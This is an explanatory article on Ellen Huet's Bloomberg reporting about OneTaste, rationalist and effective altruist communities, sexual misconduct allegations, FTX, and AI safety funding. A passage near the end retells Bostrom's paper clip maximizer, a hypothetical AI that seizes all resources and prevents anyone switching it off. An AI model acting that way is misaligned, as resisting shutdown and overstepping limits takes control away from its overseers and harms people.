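# Ellen Huet's Bloomberg reporting on rationalists, effective altruism and Sam Altman

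## Ellen Huet and the communities in the reporting

Ellen Huet is an American journalist and features writer at Bloomberg News who covers technology companies and the subcultures of Silicon Valley. In March 2023, Bloomberg Businessweek published Huet's investigation into allegations of sexual misconduct, from harassing remarks to assault, among rationalists and effective altruists. These two overlapping communities built the field of AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Huet also reported *Foundering: The OpenAI Story*, a 2024 podcast season about OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

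### Career and other reporting

Huet covered crime and breaking news at the San Francisco Chronicle, wrote about technology as a staff writer at Forbes, and joined Bloomberg in December 2015. Huet's Audible biography mentions an interest in "strange and complex subcultures". The one Huet has followed longest is OneTaste, a San Francisco company that Nicole Daedone co-founded in 2004. OneTaste sold courses in "orgasmic meditation", a fifteen-minute practice in which a partner, usually a clothed man, strokes a woman's genitals. In June 2018 Businessweek published Huet's article "The Dark Side of the Orgasmic Meditation Company", which set out allegations of coercion and abusive labour practices. That November Huet reported that the FBI was investigating the company. Daedone and Rachel Cherwitz, the former head of sales, were indicted on federal charges in 2023, and a Brooklyn jury convicted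 them of forced labour conspiracy in June 2025.

In *Onetaste Founder Nicole Daedone Sentenced to Nine Years in Prison*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York described a scheme that ran from about 2006 to May 2018. Prosecutors said the company drew in young women by promising to heal sexual trauma, then made them dependent on the company. Its leaders encouraged members to open lines of credit to pay for courses, kept them under constant watch in communal homes, collected details of their past trauma and deprived them of sleep. Once members were loyal and in debt, Daedone and Cherwitz had them work long hours, often seven days a week, for little or no pay, and coerced some into sex with investors and clients. On 30 March 2026 the judge sentenced Daedone to nine years in prison and Cherwitz to six and a half, and awarded about $888,000 to seven victims.

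Both women maintain their innocence. According to Fortune (2025), Cherwitz's lawyer told the jury that members knew what OneTaste was about, chose it, and left when they no longer liked it. The defence has since filed notice of appeal. The National Law Review commentary *When Persuasion Becomes a Crime* (2026) treats the case as a test of whether the state may punish the persuasive power of ideas. Much of the dispute is about how much psychological pressure turns a choice into coercion.

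As things stand, the verdict supports the central charge of the 2018 article, although the jury was trying two executives and had no reason to rule on Huet's reporting. *Orgasm Inc*, a 2022 Netflix documentary about OneTaste, warrants more caution. Huet was its main narrator, according to Huet's *Selected Talks & Media*, and Michigan Public (2025) reported that key evidence described in the film was fabricated.

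Huet's book on the company, *Empire of Orgasm*, came out in the second half of 2025. The British publisher's advance listing gave the date as 4 September, and the Los Angeles Times and the Los Angeles Review of Books both reviewed it on 18 November. Huet continued to cover the story, and Bloomberg Government's *OneTaste Founder Sentenced to 9 Years in Prison* (2026) credits the report to Patricia Hurtado and Huet. As of November 2026, Huet's own page for the book still listed the job at Bloomberg News.

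Huet's podcast work began in 2020 with *Foundering*, Bloomberg's serialised show about technology companies, of which she has hosted two seasons. The first covered WeWork, the office-rental company, and its co-founder Adam Neumann in seven parts. It won first place for audio in a national business journalism contest and was a finalist for the Livingston Award, a prize for young reporters. The second, released in 2024, covered OpenAI. Huet describes it as a chronicle of the company that also "analyzes the trustworthiness of its leader".

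Huet has since reported *The Chatbot Delusions*, a Businessweek feature with Bloomberg colleague Rachel Metz about people who lost touch with reality after long exchanges with chatbots. It was a finalist in the AI category of the Online Journalism Awards. According to the awards entry, the two spent two months talking to nearly twenty people who had experienced such delusions or watched a relative go through them, and examined how the large AI companies were responding. Unlike most of Huet's earlier reporting, the feature describes harm that has no founder or group behind it.

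Elsewhere, Huet keeps returning to the same kind of subject, a magnetic founder and an organisation that expects its members to give a great deal to its mission. The summary of *Empire of Orgasm* on Huet's page says that Daedone hoped to make orgasmic meditation as widespread as yoga, and describes the "militant loyalty" she inspired. On the same page, Eliot Brown, who co-wrote a book about WeWork, praises Huet's book as a tale about "the collision of founder worship and cult behavior". Julia M. Klein, in a Los Angeles Times review also carried by Magzter, calls Daedone charismatic and traces the technique to earlier "cult-like groups". Blurbs and friendly reviews are weak evidence of a reporter's method, but these are consistent with Huet's choice of subjects. None of them classes rationalists or effective altruists with OneTaste, so they don't support taking the comparison any further.

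### Rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers

The rationalists are a community that tries to reason without bias and worries about AI. It grew from the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, and from LessWrong, the online forum he started in 2009. Members discuss how to match their confidence to the evidence, how to notice their own errors, and what a machine much smarter than people might do. Two organisations in Berkeley, across the bay from San Francisco, gave the forum a physical centre. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the AI safety organisation Yudkowsky founded, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) ran workshops that taught the forum's habits of reasoning in person.

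Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that began in Britain. Its members, called EAs, use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supports the movement's groups and conferences, and its Community Health team handles reports of misconduct. In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of the book *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao places the mathematical idea of expected value at the core of the movement. Expected value is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be.

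The idea can lead to conclusions far from ordinary charity. In a 2013 paper William MacAskill, a co-founder of EA who was then a doctoral student, compared a graduate who takes a job at a charity with one who gets rich and donates. If the rich graduate pays for two workers at charities ten times as cost-effective as the one the graduate would otherwise have joined, the donations do twenty times as much good as the direct work. If half of what the graduate would have achieved at the charity would have happened anyway, the advantage doubles to forty. Hao calls the inputs arbitrary, and the result does depend entirely on them. If the donor had funded workers at an equally cost-effective charity, the factor would have been four. The argument gave rise to the slogan "earn to give", which became one of EA's best known.

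EAs choose causes the same way, looking for problems that are large, solvable and neglected. MacAskill named three in a 2018 talk: global health, factory farming, and existential risks, meaning dangers that could destroy humanity or ruin its future. Existential risks include out-of-control AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Even a tiny reduction in such a risk can matter a great deal. If ten billion lives are at stake, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves ten thousand lives in expectation, and counting everyone who might be born later makes the figure vastly larger. The moral case for counting those future people comes from longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter greatly in ethics. Longtermism is the part of EA that leads most directly to a focus on AI.

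The rationalists reached this worry by thinking about intelligence, and the EAs reached it by ranking causes. A person can still clearly belong to only one community, such as an EA who cares only about malaria nets or a rationalist who gives nothing to charity.

AI safety, by contrast, is a field of research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, up to human extinction. The people in it include academics and company engineers who belong to neither community. In the years around 2021, though, much of its money and many of its recruits came through EA. Hao writes that the two movements' forums urged readers to take jobs at the leading AI companies to steer them. Many of OpenAI's safety staff were early adherents of EA. The newcomers brought shared terms into the industry, such as "timelines" for how soon powerful AI will arrive and "p(doom)" for the probability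 that it ends in catastrophe. Some of them later went to Anthropic, the rival company that Dario and Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff announced in 2021. These moves are one reason some of the same people appear in stories about Berkeley's rationalists and stories about OpenAI.

### Shared houses and shared funders

Rents in the Bay Area were high and the work was unusual, and many of these people shared group houses with others who held the same beliefs. According to Hao, EAs in Silicon Valley largely worked, lived, partied and dated only among themselves, and were careless about keeping their personal and professional lives separate. The region's tech industry was heavily male and had a long-standing polyamorous scene, in which people have several partners with everyone's knowledge. Hao is a severe critic of EA and describes the scene at its most closed, so her account is a poor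 guide to the movement in other cities. Even so, in a small field with few employers, a housemate could also be a colleague, a former partner, or a friend of the person deciding on a grant.

Funding drew the communities closer together because so much of it came from one source. In 2011 Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the former journalist Cari Tuna, formed a partnership with GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky had founded after leaving a hedge fund. The partnership took the name Open Philanthropy and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It began funding AI safety in 2015, when hardly anyone else did. Personal and professional ties overlapped here too, as Karnofsky later married Daniela Amodei.

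Huet's March 2023 investigation showed how quickly the field had become rich. Open Philanthropy's grants to longtermist causes rose from $2 million in 2015 to over $100 million in 2021. Hao cites estimates by a member of the EA community, combined with Open Philanthropy's data, that put all EA-backed funding for AI safety above $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after an average of less than half that over the previous seven years. Both sets of figures show a jump at about the same time, but Huet's covers one funder and includes causes such as pandemic prevention, while Hao's covers several funders and AI alone.

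The field Huet described in 2023 was already wealthy by the standards of a few years before, but it has grown much larger since, and those sums now look small. The funder renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, and in its announcement Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had so far given more than $4 billion across all causes on behalf of Moskovitz and Tuna. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and training new people for the field came to $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone, more than in all of 2025. These totals exclude biosecurity, so they are not directly comparable with Huet's figures.

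### The collapse of FTX

For a short time, a second fortune, Sam Bankman-Fried's, seemed about to rival the first. He studied physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had planned to become an academic, but by his own account, a lunch with MacAskill persuaded him to pursue earning to give instead. Bankman-Fried later co-founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and became the best-known EA in the world. At the start of 2022 he announced the FTX Future Fund, which was to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. Projects on AI risk and pandemics were among those that came to rely on it.

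FTX collapsed in November 2022. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and he received a 25-year prison sentence. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). His appeal rested partly on the claim that FTX was never insolvent. Some of its investments became lucrative after the bankruptcy, especially a stake in Anthropic that helped repay customers, as the technology writer Molly White notes in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal*. The court held that later gains had no bearing on whether he had committed fraud.

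The damage to EA was immediate. The Future Fund vanished, leaving a large gap in the budgets of the causes it had supported. Open Philanthropy became more dominant, even though its own available assets had fallen by half before partly recovering. Many people in the tech industry stopped calling themselves EAs. Hao writes that many saw the fraud as a symptom of something rotten in the movement as a whole. That is a lot to infer from one man's crimes, but it was natural for reporters to test the idea. EA promised to do good by careful calculation, and its most famous donor had stolen from customers, so reporters began to ask how its organisations handled money and power and how they treated their own members. Huet's investigation appeared four months after the collapse.

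## The March 2023 investigation of sexual misconduct

Huet's Businessweek investigation came out on 7 March 2023. Based on interviews with eight women from all levels of the rationalist, EA and AI safety scene, Huet wrote that sexual harassment and abuse were "distressingly common" there. Five of the women said that men in the community had committed sexual assault or lesser misconduct against them. The figure does not show how many of the five alleged assault. Other complaints were about demeaning remarks, and about influential older men who used the scene's acceptance of age gaps and polyamory to find more partners. Huet did not treat age gaps or polyamory as harmful in themselves.

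### Named accounts, anonymous accounts and documents

Sonia Joseph, who had moved to the Bay Area to work in AI, spoke on the record. At 22 she had dinner with a startup founder from rationalist circles, a man of about forty whom others had encouraged her to meet. Joseph says he defended sexual relationships between twelve-year-old girls and adult men as a way of passing on knowledge, then followed her home and insisted on staying. He slept on her living-room floor, and she felt unsafe until he left in the morning. Joseph later had a relationship with an AI researcher from the same circles, whom she accuses of sexual misconduct. She reported the matter to the San Francisco police. She says people then questioned her mental health to discredit her. She later moved to Canada, where she still worked in AI. Huet did not name either man.

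Angela Pang, 28, also used her own name. She says someone in the community assaulted her, at first admitted wrongdoing, and later denied it. Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, an AI researcher at Google Brain, said that men who had partners flirted with her at EA meetups and lectured her on how outdated monogamy was. She had written about this on the EA Forum but removed the post after readers heavily downvoted it. Rochelle Shen, who used to run a group house close to the rationalists, recalled that a mediator in a misconduct case kept asking her to think of the accused man's career.

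In one of the most serious accounts of retaliation, an anonymous woman says that a prominent AI researcher sexually abused her, and that she lost job offers, conference talks and invitations to AI events after she confronted him. She withheld her name for fear of reprisals, which is understandable in a field with so few employers. Her anonymity also prevents outsiders from asking the employers and organisers involved why they changed their minds.

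The best-documented case dates from 2018 and concerns a rationalist who volunteered and worked for CFAR. Two people who had been in relationships with him, both 19 and about half his age, said he used drugs and emotional manipulation to push them into extreme sadomasochistic scenes far beyond their limits. CFAR had already investigated earlier claims against him. A CFAR committee responded to the new allegations by circulating a summary of that investigation, which largely cleared him, called him an "ally" and credited him with "a sense of heroic responsibility". After an outcry, CFAR described its response as "terribly inadequate", disbanded the committee and banned him from its events. He did not respond to Huet's requests for comment. CFAR's own statements document how it handled the complaints, but the evidence for what happened in the relationships is the two people's accounts.

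### The TIME investigation

Huet credited Charlotte Alter, whose investigation for TIME came out in February 2023. Alter interviewed more than thirty current and former EAs and people who lived among them. Seven women described misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault, much of it in the Bay Area and some in three other states and abroad. TIME checked their accounts with other people involved, with friends they had told soon afterwards, and against documents and screenshots from the time. Joseph's roommate, for instance, confirmed that Joseph had told her about a dinner in 2018 that appears to be the one Huet describes. Joseph, Gopalakrishnan and Shen appear in both articles, and some of the anonymous women may too, so the two investigations together have fewer than fifteen independent witnesses.

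TIME's most detailed case took place in a Victorian house in San Francisco where about a third of the residents were effective altruists. In late 2021 a woman accused her ex-boyfriend, who ran the house with another woman, of sexual misconduct. His co-leader, who said he had once climbed into her bed without her consent, recommended that he step down. He denied both allegations and said the co-leader was using them to keep control of the house. The San Francisco police confirmed that both women had filed reports but would not release them.

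The residents debated the case in a shared document. One of them estimated that 1 to 10 per cent of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, and concluded that everyone there had a 27 to 96 per cent chance of living with someone who had done something horrible. Those figures fit a household of about 31 people. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of being an offender, the chance of at least one offender is 1 − 0.99³¹, or about 27 per cent. At 10 per cent each, it is 1 − 0.9³¹, or about 96 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, but the residents had to decide how likely it was that this particular man had done what he was accused of, and the calculation leaves out the two women's accusations against him.

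They brought in a mediator, who recommended that both leaders step down, although only the man was accused. In the end only he resigned. According to the female co-leader, the mediator said that the worst possible outcome would be for the man's career to be destroyed, and that the women should never go to the police. The mediator told TIME that she believed the women but that they had misrepresented her words, and that she often advises against involving the police because it can retraumatise people.

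TIME interviewed more widely and looked closely at how effective altruists handled complaints among themselves. Huet covered the rationalist community, drew on CFAR's own documents, reported the effect on women's careers in AI, and linked the conduct to beliefs about an AI apocalypse.

### The outside review of a senior EA

In one of TIME's anonymous accounts, a woman said that an influential EA had arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview and had her stay at his home, where he told her that he needed to masturbate before seeing her. Later that February, the board of Effective Ventures UK, including Zabel and Beckstead, announced that the account was about one of its own members, who had resigned on 11 February. Effective Ventures (EV) was the umbrella organisation that housed CEA. The man's version differed from the article's in scope and emphasis, but he accepted that he had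 made significant mistakes.

The woman had gone to Julia Wise, CEA's community liaison, in 2021. Wise spoke to the man and warned several of his colleagues, and the woman thanked her. But Wise did not tell the full board until the article appeared. When a forum reader asked whether anything would have happened without the article, Wise replied that she hoped so but could not be sure.

EV's British and American boards hired the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills to examine the man's conduct and CEA's response. EV reported in early 2024 that the boards had concluded that he repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in younger women with less influence than he had, sometimes after Wise had told him such behaviour was inappropriate. In at least one case he kept trying to contact a woman who had asked him to stop. He said this finding confused him, but he called the overall impression broadly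 accurate and said he deeply regretted his actions. The boards barred him from EV activities for two years from his resignation and required him to take training on sexual misconduct.

The boards also faulted CEA's Community Health team. Wise was a friend of the man, no policy set out when she should hand a case to a colleague or take it to the boards, and the team did too little to follow up with at least one of the women. The boards found no clear evidence that friendship had biased Wise, and they disciplined nobody on the team. Only the boards and their lawyers have seen the full report, and the people interviewed had no chance to respond to it. But lawyers from outside the movement questioned the man, several women and the staff, and read messages from the time, so the findings are stronger evidence than an interview alone. They concern only this man and the Community Health team, not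 any of the cases Huet described.

### Objections to Huet's article

Readers on LessWrong and the EA Forum, some of whom already knew the cases, complained that Huet had not mentioned that some of the accused men had been banned for years. A newcomer would have assumed that they were still welcome. The objection doesn't apply to the CFAR volunteer, whose ban Huet reported. Others replied that the bans were only partial and that some leaders had later softened towards the men.

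Neither community has an authority that can expel anyone, and each organisation controls only its own events, grants and offices. Catherine Low (2023) wrote in a comment on *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women, non-binary and trans people* that CEA's team does not want anyone at its events whom it has good reason to think committed a serious offence such as assault, however valuable the person's work. She said it had made about five exceptions in thousands of conference applications over seven years, for example when the victim did not want action taken. If the only worry is how someone behaves in person, the team generally does not try to block remote work or research funding, so a man banned from its conferences could still work in the field. Huet's article would have been fairer if it had included the dates and the bans, but they would not have shown that the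 women's complaints were out of date.

EAs also protested that their movement was being blamed for cases that mostly concerned rationalists. The article's cases do tend to involve rationalists. CFAR is a rationalist organisation, and Huet placed Joseph's dinner companion in the rationalist sphere. But TIME, describing what seems to be the same incident, called him a prominent man in AI research connected to EA, and both labels may be accurate. Open Philanthropy, an EA funder, gave MIRI $7.7 million in 2019, according to Huet. The distinction is more useful for deciding on remedies, because CEA can exclude someone from its conferences but can't control who comes to a rationalist house party.

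The most serious objection is that eight interviews can't show that misconduct is unusually common among thousands of people. One commenter cited a 2015 essay by the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander, which argues that a writer can find plenty of true stories about wrongdoers in any large enough population, even one that offends less than others. Defenders of the article answered that most victims never report an assault and even fewer will describe it to a journalist, so the eight interviews would reflect only some of the cases. Some victims tell only a therapist, some fear that the man would recognise them, and some worry about damaging EA's work.

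But women in other places keep silent too. Under-reporting hides cases everywhere, and it can make one community look better than another only if victims in the first report less often. If two communities each record ten cases per thousand people, but half of the victims report in one and a tenth in the other, the true rates are twenty and a hundred per thousand. The fear of losing work that Huet's sources described is a reason to suspect that victims report less often in a small professional world, but nobody has measured the difference.

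Women in the discussion described different experiences of EA. One wrote that she enjoyed the community, had seen nothing there that made it seem worse than other communities, and was tired of positive reports like hers counting for less. Another said she had not experienced sexual harassment but had found casual sexism in EA demoralising. She dealt only with EAs, not rationalists, and said that the way men in Huet's article talk about women felt very familiar.

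### Surveys and case counts

In December 2022, before either article appeared, Low and a colleague at CEA, Anu Oak, started a project to collect evidence on the experiences of women and gender minorities in EA. They planned to draw on the movement's regular survey, feedback from conferences and reports to their own team. Low said they were open to finding that things were really bad, or not all that bad on the whole. Some forum readers wanted a firm with no ties to EA to do the work, as agencies had arranged after allegations of sexual misconduct in Antarctic research. CEA turned to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the movement, for its survey.

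In December 2023, *Announcing Surveys on Community Health, Causes, and Harassment* (Moss 2023) invited EAs to fill in two questionnaires. One covered satisfaction with the community and how it should divide its resources. The other, which CEA had requested, was mainly about sexual harassment and gender-related experiences. In March 2024, *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers 2024) reported on the general questionnaire, including reasons for dissatisfaction and the desire for more change after FTX. The results of the harassment survey do not appear to have been published. CEA later held about forty interviews for its own project, but the forum post *EA sexual harassment* reports finding no published output from it as of May 2026.

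In a survey of readers of Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, 18 per cent of women who identified as EAs said that they had been sexually harassed at work at some point in their lives, compared with 20 per cent of the other women. Outside work, the shares were 57 and 61 per cent. The questions covered a whole lifetime, so much of the harassment may have had nothing to do with EA. The other women also read a rationalist blog, so the comparison is a poor test of whether rationalist circles are worse than average. Alexander doubted that anyone could conclude anything from the results.

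The most recent detailed attempt to estimate a base rate is *EA sexual harassment*, posted on 21 May 2026. It starts from the 19 cases of interpersonal harm that CEA's team handled in 2021. The author judged that between three and six of these clearly involved sexual misconduct, divided that number by an estimated 4,700 to 10,000 EAs, and compared the result with figures from elsewhere.

| What the figure counts | Annual rate |
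|---|---|
| Sexual misconduct cases at CEA, by the author's reading | 0.03–0.13% |
| Formal investigations at leading US universities | about 0.09–0.17% |
| Disclosures to the same kind of university office | about 0.6–2% |
| Harassment of women at US workplaces, estimated from a survey | about 1–5% |

On these numbers EA looks no worse than Harvard, Stanford or MIT, and possibly better. Commenters gave several reasons to distrust the comparison. Many university staff must pass on any report they hear, but nothing similar is required when an EA confides in a colleague at another organisation. Human resources departments at EA organisations receive complaints that never reach CEA. Many of the EAs in the denominator only read the forum and give money online, whereas students and staff share a campus. CEA's count also comes from a year when the pandemic still limited gatherings.

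One critic eventually estimated that the figure was too low by a factor of two to twenty. A factor of twenty would put EA's rate at 0.6 to 2.6 per cent, about the same as the universities' disclosure rate, so EA's apparent advantage would disappear. The author thought the criticisms justified a correction of less than tenfold.

The number of reports can also rise because an institution has improved. The author had studied at Durham University, which made sexual assault easier to report and then spent several years at or near the top of the British rankings for reported assaults. A low number at CEA could likewise mean that little misconduct occurs or that few people report it.

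One commenter wrote that she had received unwanted advances at more than half of the roughly ten EA conferences she had attended, but could recall none at about twenty other professional conferences. She reported none of them to CEA because each seemed minor and she wasn't sure what the rules were in EA, which is both a profession and a social circle. At any other conference, she wrote, she would have known at once that the behaviour was out of bounds. By contrast, another woman, who works in Washington, said tipsy older men routinely groped her at work events there. When something similar happened at an AI policy event close to EA, the organisers were far more helpful than she would have expected elsewhere.

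Several people doubted that the comparison mattered, since a movement devoted to reducing suffering should want to do better than average anyway. A woman who had been in EA for years argued that it mattered in practice, because if EA is safer than the places women would go instead, frightening them away puts them at greater risk.

That exchange was heated largely because of a case at CEA itself. In early 2026 a former member of its events team wrote publicly that a colleague had circulated a document containing a sexualised description of her rape, which was unrelated to her work. She said several senior leaders received the document and did nothing to protect her for about nine months. She complained, resigned and appealed. A second external investigation found that the conduct was sexual harassment under British equality law and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The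 colleague left, CEA's chief executive apologised to her in writing, and she reached a settlement that left her free to speak.

The same woman had written in *On sexism in the effective altruism community* (2025) that she found EA neither particularly sexist nor particularly free of sexism. In the 2026 discussion she said she was no longer sure she believed this.

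## The argument that fear of AI catastrophe excuses harm

Huet argued that fear of an AI catastrophe gave people in these communities a reason to overlook abuse and gave opportunists a way to excuse it.

The argument starts from many members' belief that AI could kill everyone within a few decades and that they are among the few people trying to prevent it. They also live with, date, hire and fund one another, so whoever hears a complaint probably shares the mission and may well know the accused man. Almost any complaint looks minor next to human extinction, especially if the man's work seems useful. A woman who keeps pressing her complaint starts to look like a threat to the work, and she is the one who loses friends, invitations and jobs.

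Huet closes with the paper clip maximizer, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. Someone gives a very capable AI the single goal of making as many paper clips as possible. The AI isn't hostile to people, but because it values only paper clips, it takes all the raw material it can get, stops anyone from switching it off, and eventually turns everything into paper clips, including people. AI safety researchers tell the story to show how a harmless goal can end in disaster. Huet applies it to the researchers themselves, who would ignore the damage around them and think only of "their own kind of paper clip: saving the world". She concedes that the allegations do not make AI safety any less important.

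The comparison fits a person who counts nothing except extinction, but even that person has to miscalculate to end up protecting an abuser. Suppose colleagues believe that a man's research makes extinction very slightly less likely. In expected-value terms that could be worth thousands of lives, so they might put up with a great deal to keep him. But they are assuming that nobody else would do the work if he left, and they have left out the women he harms. If his behaviour drives away two researchers as good as he is, keeping him loses twice as much as it gains. So a belief in high stakes produces the excuse only if people also assume that the accused is hard to replace and that his accusers are not.

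### What the quotations support

There is good evidence that members sincerely believe AI could wipe out humanity. Qiaochu Yuan, a former rationalist, told Huet that once he seriously considered that this could happen in twenty years, he left his mathematics PhD, stopped planning for retirement and drifted away from old friends. The overlap of members' work, money and private lives is also well documented.

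There is less evidence that people weighed complaints against the risk of extinction. Two women describe it directly. Joseph had heard stories of sexual misconduct by male leaders, and says that when she asked around, her peers dismissed them as minor character flaws next to the threat of an AI apocalypse. The anonymous woman who lost job offers after confronting a prominent researcher says people told her that such allegations held back AI safety, and that one of those people suggested she kill herself. Both women were recalling private conversations with people Huet does not name, so outsiders can't check what those people said.

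The other two examples are less direct. CFAR's committee called the accused man "aligned with CFAR's goals and strategy", which shows that his usefulness to a mission counted in his favour. CFAR's workshops did draw people into AI safety, but any charity could have written that sentence. Huet then says Rochelle Shen heard "the same justification" from a mediator, but as Shen remembers it, the mediator talked about the man's career and the consequences for the community and didn't mention AI.

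Huet links the belief to the misconduct through Yuan, who said that the prospect of the end of the world "really distorts your ability to care about anything else". The article then says this inability to care was most apparent in the treatment of women. Yuan's own examples were his degree, his savings and his friends. He makes it plausible that believers would neglect other things, but the further claim that they would excuse abuse is Huet's.

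The article also contains a different explanation. Huet wrote that many rationalists thought their reasoning led to superior conclusions and made the moral codes of "NPCs" obsolete. Some rationalists used this term for outsiders, after the non-player characters in video games, who are background figures that do little. The man who, over dinner with Joseph, defended sex between adults and twelve-year-olds fits this explanation much better. His argument was about passing on knowledge and did not depend on fear of AI.

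The cases in which women gave their names may understate the risk of complaining. In the EA Forum discussion *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg News* (2023), one commenter pointed out that women are more willing to be identified when the community has already turned against the man. Women who met with retaliation have more reason to stay anonymous. Another commenter replied that an anonymous woman might also have received support, or might never have reported the incident. Both points are reasonable, and they make the later bans in the best-known cases a poor guide to what happened in the others.

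The outcry over CFAR's handling of its case is evidence against a strong version of Huet's argument. Much of it came from people within the community who wanted the man gone, and many of them presumably feared AI as much as the committee did. When a participant in the forum discussion asked whether the episode should count for or against the community, someone else answered that it counted against it, because many of the people who had shown bad judgement kept their positions.

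### Churches, universities and film studios

Churches and universities have protected abusers for reasons unrelated to AI. They reasoned that the institution did important work, the man was valuable to it, and a scandal would hurt everyone. A commenter in the same discussion recommended *Citadels of Pride*, a book about abuse in places such as Hollywood and the arts, and saw the same pattern among EAs and rationalists. In this pattern, work and private life have no clear boundary, powerful men control the money, speaking up is risky, and there is no good channel for complaints. All of that was true of the Bay Area scene, and it would explain much of what Huet found.

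The size of the stakes and the deadline might still set fear of AI apart. A university can't plausibly say that humanity's survival depends on a particular professor, although a church that believes in eternal damnation can make a claim just as large. An institution that expects to be around in a century has to live with the consequences of a cover-up, but someone who expects the decisive years to come soon can keep telling a complainant that this is the wrong moment until the complaint no longer matters.

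A fair test would compare how organisations handle complaints against AI researchers with how they handle complaints against equally senior EAs who work on malaria or factory farming. If they handled both equally badly, fear of AI would explain little. No such comparison exists. The outside review of the former Effective Ventures board member revealed ordinary failings, such as a missing policy and poor follow-up, none of which depends on a belief about extinction.

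### Whether there is anything to explain

Some LessWrong readers argued that if rationalists and EAs harass women no more often than the people they are drawn from, it makes no sense to look for a special cause in their beliefs about AI. This is a sound reply to the claim that abuse is unusually common among them, but the available figures don't settle whether that claim is true.

Defenders of the article can answer that the main issue was always how people responded after a woman complained, not the number of incidents. A community could have an average rate of assault and still have an unusual way of talking victims out of reporting it. But if people regularly excuse offenders, some will offend again, so an unusually bad response should eventually raise the number of incidents.

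A calculation posted on LessWrong gives a rival explanation based on the ratio of men to women rather than on beliefs. If 1 per cent of men harass women, a community of 1,000 people that is 10 per cent women has 100 women and 900 men, 9 of whom are harassers. A community of the same size with equal numbers of men and women has 500 women and 5 harassers. The first community has nine times as many harassers per woman, although its men are no more likely to harass.

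The ninefold gap assumes that each harasser targets the same number of women however few there are, as a man might if he kept approaching women until he found a partner. If each harasser instead targets a fixed share of the women around him, a woman's risk depends only on the number of harassers, and the gap shrinks to a ratio of nine to five.

| Women among 1,000 people | Harassers | Risk per woman, same number of targets each | Risk per woman, same share of women targeted |
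|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 9 times | 1.8 times |
| 300 | 7 | 2.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 500 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Both versions assume that all harassers are men and all victims are women, that men in the two communities are equally likely to harass someone, and that everyone mixes freely. Surveys of EAs have generally found that between a quarter and a third of respondents are women, so the middle row is closest to the movement as a whole. Some technical AI circles may be closer to the top row.

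On these assumptions, women in EA could face anything from slightly more harassment than in a gender-balanced community to more than twice as much, and so could women in any field with the same proportion of men. The gender ratio could therefore explain why women found harassment "distressingly common", but not why a friend would tell a woman that her complaint endangers AI safety.

### Jessica Taylor and the psychotic breaks

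Huet also linked fear of AI to mental illness, a separate claim that needs its own evidence. The main witness is Jessica Taylor, a researcher who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), Taylor described a psychotic break in October 2017. She believed she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers. For several days she was catatonic, afraid that moving would hurt someone. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two more weeks in a halfway house, which Huet reported as three weeks in hospital.

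Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, offered a different explanation in a comment on the post. He argued that most and perhaps all of the people in a cluster of similar breakdowns had ties to a circle around one critic of MIRI and CFAR, or to a splinter group called the Zizians. He wrote that this circle encouraged heavy drug use and distrust of institutions, and steered people away from psychiatric treatment. The critic rejected this account. After they spoke, Alexander added an update saying they agreed that related psychoses had occurred around 2017 in one part of the community, but not on the cause.

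Readers found Alexander persuasive. His comment reached 382 points on LessWrong while Taylor's post fell from over 200 to 61, as Taylor noted in a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). She answered Alexander point by point there, writing that she had taken psychedelics before she knew the critic well, and that at least two other former MIRI employees had become psychotic without much contact with the critic or the Zizians. She added that two people who had been psychotic and did know the critic said he wasn't the main cause, though a third said a fixation on him had helped bring on the illness.

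Taylor lists many causes. Her job involved thinking about AI strategy, and MIRI's staff took seriously the possibility that someone might build an AI that tortured enormous numbers of people. She looked for evil in her own character because it could be catastrophic if she one day helped to create such an AI. She was also reading about hell and demonic possession at the time, and had gone three nights without sleep after a psychedelic trip. But in the follow-up she says the main problem was being unable, most of the time, to talk about her frightening ideas, rather than the ideas themselves.

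MIRI had become secretive about its research. Staff were not supposed to ask colleagues what they were working on, and people told Taylor that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract. She says her boss, Nate Soares, told her that the pieces needed for human-level AI probably already existed and encouraged her to work out how to fit them together. Soares later said he had not meant to say this was likely and had not expected her to succeed.

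Outsiders cannot determine how much drugs, lost sleep, secrecy or fear each contributed to this. But the timing matters, and Huet's passage leaves out that Taylor broke down three to four months after leaving MIRI in June 2017. A commenter on the EA Forum erred in the opposite direction, saying that, as far as they knew, no MIRI researcher had suffered a psychotic break in about a decade. That claim is consistent with Taylor's account only if it excludes people who had already resigned.

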